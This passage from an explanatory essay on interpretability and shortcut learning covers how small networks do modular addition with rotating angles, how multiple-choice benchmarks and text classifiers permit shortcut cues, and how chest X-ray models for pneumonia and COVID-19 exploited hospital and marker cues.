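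The question is still open. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) describes the mechanisms as debated and proposes another account, in which a model holds the carry as a continuous quantity and rounds it imprecisely. If that is right, the carry is present, but as something like 0.9 rather than 1, so a search for a carry that is either 0 or 1 could miss or misdescribe it.

### Addition on a clock face

Researchers have traced addition much more completely in small networks trained only to add. The usual task is addition modulo a number, which keeps only the remainder after division by that number, as on a clock, where five hours after nine is two. Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113 in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). An engineer would add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the result was 113 or more. But the network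 received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no digits and no indication of which number was larger.

It learned to turn each number into an angle. For a whole number k, let w = 2πk/113. The network represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b likewise. It combines them by the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

and its counterpart for the sine. It then gives every possible answer c a score proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)). This equals 1, the highest value a cosine can take, when a + b − c is a multiple of 113, which is to say when c is the right answer.

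The same method works for smaller numbers. To add 5 and 4 modulo 7, we replace 113 with 7. The right answer is 2, since 9 − 7 = 2, and the scores are as follows:

| Candidate answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Score with k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

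One value of k is enough in principle, but adding a second widens the right answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.60. The wider lead matters more with 113 candidates, because with k = 1 alone the answers next to the right one would score 0.998. The network used five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

Several tests support this account. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores, and replacing the scores with this sum reduced the error. Removing the five frequencies from the network reduced its performance to chance, while removing all the others improved it slightly.

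The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It first memorised them and did badly on the rest. Its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the data. The rotation method had been developing gradually before then. The late jump came as weight decay, which penalises large weights, removed what the network had memorised.

#### Pizza and logarithms

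Networks trained on this task don't all use the same procedure. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues call the rotation method the Clock, and found that some small transformers use another, the Pizza. Roughly, the Pizza averages the two positions on the circle to find the angle halfway between them, then doubles that angle. On a clock, the point halfway between 2 and 4 is 3, and doubling it gives 6. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that training settings can determine which mechanism a network learns. It also proposes that a single abstract algorithm covers these mechanisms, so whether two networks use the same method depends partly on how abstractly we describe it.

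*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) also found rotation in a very different network, which receives the numbers as images and produces an image of the answer.

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) finds that networks that multiply modulo a prime do so by adding logarithms. Modulo 7, for example, 5 is the remainder of 3⁵ and 4 is the remainder of 3⁴. Adding the exponents gives 3⁹, whose remainder is 6, the same as that of 5 × 4 = 20. According to the paper, researchers had missed this method because they used a mathematical tool suited to addition, which made the networks seem to use a messy mixture of all frequencies. With a tool suited to multiplication, the mixture reduces to a few frequencies. Neurons in large models that look like unrelated heuristics may likewise belong to a general method that nobody has yet found the right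 way to describe.

### An unfamiliar method need not be a shortcut

The modular network does not use the school method, but its own method is not a shortcut. The network closely follows the cosine formula, which gives the right answer the highest score for all 12,769 pairs, so the method would not fail on any choice of test pairs.

Arithmetic has real shortcuts too. A language model writes the leftmost digit of its answer first, although that digit may depend on carries that start at the far right. *The Shape of Addition* cites research which found that models look only a short way ahead for these carries. Suppose a model looks one column ahead. If the digits there add up to 10 or more, there is a carry, and if they add up to 8 or less, there isn't. If they add up to 9, as one in ten random pairs of digits does, there is a carry only if the next column to the right produces one. Such a rule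 would do well on random sums but, unlike rotation, would fail on those with long chains of carries, such as 4,445 + 5,555, even though its individual steps would look more like the school method.

The addition that large models do without written working is harder to classify. Combining an estimate of the sum with its last digit works as long as the estimate is within five of the true sum. That is easy for two-digit numbers, but for six-digit numbers the estimate must be accurate to about one part in 100,000. If a model had only these two paths, its accuracy should fall quickly as the numbers get longer, whereas carrying works at any length. But *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained* (2024), which analysed 44 small transformers trained on multi-digit addition, subtraction or both, reports that such networks can learn and combine several precise algorithms.

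## How often do trained networks skip the stages an engineer would build?

The small networks that add by rotating angles never carry a digit, while the model that named the capital of Texas used the intermediate step an engineer would expect. We can't tell from single cases like these how common either outcome is. To measure a rate, researchers would need three things:

- a sample of tasks and networks that they had not picked because something went wrong;
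- a list of stages agreed in advance, since a network can skip the stages of one engineered design and match those of another, as VGG-16 may have done with bags of features;
- a test, inside each network, of whether it uses each stage.

The closest studies each lack at least one of these. Tenney and colleagues had a list of eight linguistic analyses, but they tested only whether BERT encoded them. Elazar and colleagues tested whether a network used such properties, but they too studied only BERT. Broader audits mostly count shortcuts, but shortcuts and skipped stages can each occur without the other.

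### How researchers choose their cases

Collecting failures is a sensible way to find out what they have in common, but it is a poor way to estimate how often they happen, because a network that can't recognise a cow on a beach makes a more striking paper than one that can. Geirhos and colleagues began their review of shortcut learning with a collection of such failures, and they also mention a network that may label an empty green hillside "a herd of grazing sheep".

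Suppose 100 out of 1,000 networks depend on a shortcut, and researchers publish half of these cases but only one in 20 of the other 900. The literature will contain 50 networks with a shortcut and 45 without. A reader who counted papers would put the rate at 53%, when it is really 10%. These publication rates are invented, but any large difference between them would distort the count.

Test sets designed as traps measure how a network handles certain cases, not how often those cases occur. BERT's near-zero scores on HANS, for example, come from pairs that McCoy and colleagues wrote to defeat the overlap rule, and such pairs are rare in MultiNLI.

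Studies that look for familiar stages may have the opposite bias. A probe for word classes can't discover an intermediate result that no linguist has named. A researcher whose probe fails can also try another layer or a stronger probe, and may stop after the first success. We don't know how large either bias is, so we can't assume they cancel out.

### Shortcuts in multiple-choice tests

In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) examined up to 1,000 questions from each of 12 multiple-choice benchmarks and counted opportunities to skip the intended stages. The benchmarks range from primary-school science to graduate-level questions, so they are a broader sample than a list of known failures.

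Three large models saw only the answer choices, picked one, and then guessed the question. The researchers counted an answer as a shortcut if the models' majority choice was right but the guessed question didn't match the real one. If the questions matched, they assumed the models had inferred the question and answered it as intended.

By this measure, 31% of the questions in HellaSwag, a test of everyday situations, have a shortcut. The figure is 23% for SocialIQA, which covers social situations, and 12% for MMLU. For TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, it is 83% if every correct answer given without the question counts as a shortcut, but 6% if the guessed question must also be wrong.

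Even the 6% is uncertain. GPT-5 judged whether the questions matched, and it agreed with human annotators on 82% of 271 items. The published scores imply that it wrongly reported a mismatch for roughly one in eight matching questions, so its mistakes could make up most of the 6%. The true share could also be higher, because a matching question doesn't prove that the models inferred the question to reach their answer.

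Balepur and colleagues also gave ten models the full questions. Pooled over all the benchmarks, accuracy was 77% both on questions with a shortcut and on those without. On TruthfulQA it was 60% with a shortcut and 78% without. If the models took these shortcuts whenever they could, we would expect them to do better where the shortcut leads to the right answer. The questions with shortcuts may be harder in other ways, but these results give no sign that the shortcuts inflate ordinary scores. Removing the questions with shortcuts left the ranking of the ten models unchanged.

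### Comparing the errors of networks and people

Another approach is to compare many networks with people on the same pictures and see whether they fail on the same ones. If a person and a network have accuracies p and q, and their errors are unrelated, the share of pictures on which they are both right or both wrong should be

e = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

If they agree on a share o of the pictures and chance predicts a share e, their *error consistency* is (o − e)/(1 − e). It is 0 if they agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 if they always succeed and fail together. For example, if each is right on 80% of the pictures, e is 0.68. If they agree on 84% of the pictures, their error consistency is 0.16/0.32, or 0.5.

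*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) collected 85,120 responses from 90 people to distorted and otherwise unusual pictures, and released 17 datasets for comparing people with networks. The networks varied in design and had trained on anywhere from a million to a billion images. On most of the datasets, the best networks were more accurate than people who saw each picture only briefly. But people and networks made substantially different errors on individual pictures. In many cases, training on 10 to 1,000 times as much data made the networks' errors more like people's.

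Since then, networks have kept getting more accurate on unusual pictures. *LAION-C* (2025) tested newer networks on artificial distortions, such as mosaics and glitches, that were probably absent from their training data. The best matched or slightly surpassed people, though older networks such as ResNets remained far behind on some distortions. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) found that recent multimodal models make fewer errors of every type than earlier systems when describing scenes. The one type of error that remained significant suggests that these models sometimes rely on different parts of the image than people do.

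People also differ from one another, which limits how much agreement we should expect from a network. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) reports that people's error consistency with each other varies more across distortions when the distortions are severe. It falls most when a filter removes either the picture's broad or fine structure.

These comparisons cover many networks that nobody selected for a particular shortcut, but they don't give a rate of skipped stages. The formula for error consistency treats every picture as equally hard. If some pictures are hard for any system, a person and a network can have high error consistency even though they use different methods. Two copies of an engineered pipeline could have low error consistency if random noise disturbed them. The comparisons are also with people, and an engineer's pipeline might make different errors from both people and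 networks.

### Testing text classifiers cue by cue

*UNMASK* comes closer to counting the cues a network depends on. In this system, a language model reads training examples without their labels, proposes surface patterns, such as a negation in the hypothesis, and writes each one as a short program that can check every example. The system keeps the patterns that predict a label in one part of the training data and again in another.

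A language model then edits examples to remove a pattern while preserving the right answer. The classifier counts as dependent on the pattern if the edits reliably lower the probability it gives the associated label by more than three percentage points. The team checked 100 edits by hand and found that 94 had preserved the right answer.

| Task | Patterns tested | BERT depends on | RoBERTa depends on |
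|---|---|---|---|
| Language inference (MultiNLI) | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| Toxic comments (CivilComments) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 5 | 0 | – |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 8 | 0 | – |

Networks don't always use a strong cue in the data. In MultiNLI, a pair whose premise contains "always" or "every" and whose hypothesis contains "never" or "no" has about ten times the usual odds of being a contradiction, yet neither BERT nor RoBERTa depended on this pattern. RoBERTa also ignored three signs of contradiction that BERT used.

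Across all the rows, BERT depended on 19 of 33 patterns, or 58%, but this is not a general rate. More film reviews in the sample would lower it, and more toxic comments would raise it. The team also chose these two networks because earlier research had identified shortcuts in them. And the edits often removed several patterns at once, so an effect attributed to one pattern could have come from another. When the team removed patterns one at a time from the toxic comments, BERT depended on nine of the ten.

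Which network was more prone to shortcuts depended on the test. RoBERTa scored 74% on HANS, compared with BERT's 52%. The toxic comments were grouped by label and demographic identity, so one group might be non-toxic comments that mention a particular religion. RoBERTa's accuracy for the group it handled worst was 56%, slightly below BERT's 59%.

A count of shortcuts can miss skipped stages, as the zeros for film reviews illustrate. The patterns there were mostly words that express an opinion, which the team regards as part of the task and so does not count as shortcuts. But Pham and colleagues' shuffling tests suggest that a network may use no shortcuts by this definition and still get most reviews right without parsing them.

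### Chest X-rays from other hospitals

Medical imaging provides a natural test because a disease should look much the same at another hospital, while the scanners, the markers on the film and the mix of patients differ.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of Indiana hospitals. They trained a DenseNet on X-rays from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and kept the Indiana X-rays for testing. Their main measure is AUC, the chance that a network ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it, which is 0.5 for guessing.

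| Trained on | AUC, new patients at the training hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The networks trained at one hospital also did worse at the other, with an AUC of 0.695 for the NIH network at Mount Sinai and 0.717 for the Mount Sinai network at NIH.

Much of the 0.931 AUC from combined training comes from identifying the hospital. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and 1.2% of NIH's, so about nine in ten of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, compared with a fifth of the other X-rays. Ranking patients by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861. When patients are compared only with others from the same hospital, identifying the hospital doesn't help, and the combined network scored only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, about the same as the networks trained at one hospital.

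Those scores are still well above chance, so the network wasn't relying on the hospital alone. It also had the best AUC of the three in Indiana, although with only 39 cases there the true value could be between about 0.75 and 0.89.

A separate network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. It used the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but it could also identify the hospital without it. When the team divided X-rays into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per X-ray were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% confidence.

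#### Moving the cases between hospitals

To test whether the pneumonia network would use this cue, Zech and colleagues built five datasets, each with 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai. They kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5% and varied only the split of cases between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC, training hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
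|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the training hospitals had equal rates of the disease, the network did about as well in Indiana as it did at those hospitals. The better the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did at the training hospitals and the worse it did in Indiana. This is good evidence that the network used the hospital as a cue whenever that helped. The drop in Indiana suggests that the network also learned less about the disease because of this cue, but the small number of cases makes this less certain.

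Data from a single hospital can contain the same kind of cue. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell without error whether a portable X-ray was taken on the wards or in the emergency department. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%).

#### COVID-19

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many research teams reported networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. They often took the positive and negative X-rays from different places, so anything that distinguished the sources also predicted the diagnosis. According to *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis*, most of the published papers took their non-COVID X-rays from a collection of children aged one to five. On such data, a network could score well by telling children from adults.

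DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way as these teams. One of their datasets combined 112,120 negative X-rays from NIH with 408 positive ones taken mostly from figures in scientific papers. The other had 96,270 negative and 1,596 positive X-rays, all from one region of Spain. Networks trained on the first dataset did very well on new X-rays from it but lost half of their predictive performance on the Spanish ones. Networks trained on the Spanish X-rays also did poorly on the first dataset, even though the Spanish positives and negatives came from more similar sources.

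The team then tested particular cues, including the marker that shows the patient's left or right side, whose style differed between the sources of the X-rays. Swapping the markers between one positive and one negative X-ray multiplied the network's odds of COVID-19 by about a million for the negative one and divided them by about 280 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size generally had much less effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they tended to be in the positive X-rays, also raised the odds.

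Some evidence suggests that the networks also used the lungs. Maps of the most influential pixels sometimes highlighted them. The team also trained an image-generating network to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative, and it changed the opacity of the lungs as well as the markers. This shows that a network can learn real signs of the disease from these data, but it doesn't show how much the classifiers relied on those signs.

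DeGrave and colleagues conclude that less than half of the networks' performance came from real signs of disease. Half of the performance disappeared on the other dataset, and they suspect that some of the rest came from cues that both datasets share. For example, networks can tell a patient's sex from an X-ray at either source, which would help if more of the patients with COVID-19 were men. This is plausible, but they didn't measure how much such cues contributed. Still, a good result at another hospital can't rule out a shortcut, because the same cue may work there too.

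Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that the team audited hundreds of models. These were small variations on one representative design, so they show that the result doesn't depend on a lucky or unlucky training run. Because they aren't independent cases, we can't use them to estimate how often medical imaging networks skip stages.

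#### More recent medical models

In 2026, the text-only model in the Mirage study beat radiologists on chest X-ray questions without seeing the X-rays, so at least one recent medical benchmark still lets a model score well without using the images. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, asked a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights whether hospital discharge summaries indicated each of 16 diseases, then asked again after changing only a word for the patient's gender. Gender was irrelevant to these diagnoses, but the change altered between 9.7% and 53.5% of the answers, depending on the disease. The rate was 35.1% for diabetes and highest for hypertension.

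These figures directly measure how often a cue changes an answer, which few other studies do. They don't show that the model ignored the medical evidence in those cases, because even a small influence can change a close decision. The model is also small by 2026 standards, so the figures may not apply to leading models.

An unexpected cue in medicine isn't always the wrong one, since colour, for example, can be a real sign of disease.

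### Are stronger findings always rarer?

We might expect many datasets to let a network bypass a stage, fewer networks to depend on such a bypass, and fewer still to lack the stage altogether.

The counts give only partial support for assuming that a network will depend on any pattern the data let it use. The data permitted every pattern that *UNMASK* tested, but models used all of them on toxic comments and none on film reviews. In the pneumonia experiment, the network exploited which hospital a case came from, regardless of which of the two had more cases. Networks may nearly always use a permitted cue that is both easy to find and very informative, as the hospital was, but they may seldom use the subtler cues in multiple-choice tests.

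A network that depends on a shortcut doesn't always lack the stage an engineer would build. The ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds depended on the background but also used the bird. A network can also lack a stage without depending on any shortcut, as with the modular addition network, which shows no sign of the engineer's subtraction step.

A network can't use a stage it lacks, so networks that lack a stage can't be more common than networks that don't use it. They may be less common, because a network can encode a stage without using it, as BERT seems to do with phrase boundaries in its last layer.

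Published cases of a missing stage are also rare because a researcher has to search the whole network to make a case that the stage is absent. It is easier to show that a dataset permits a bypass, which takes only the dataset and a simple classifier. None of the X-ray studies looked inside its pneumonia or COVID-19 networks for a stage such as the outline of the lungs, so those networks may or may not have computed one.
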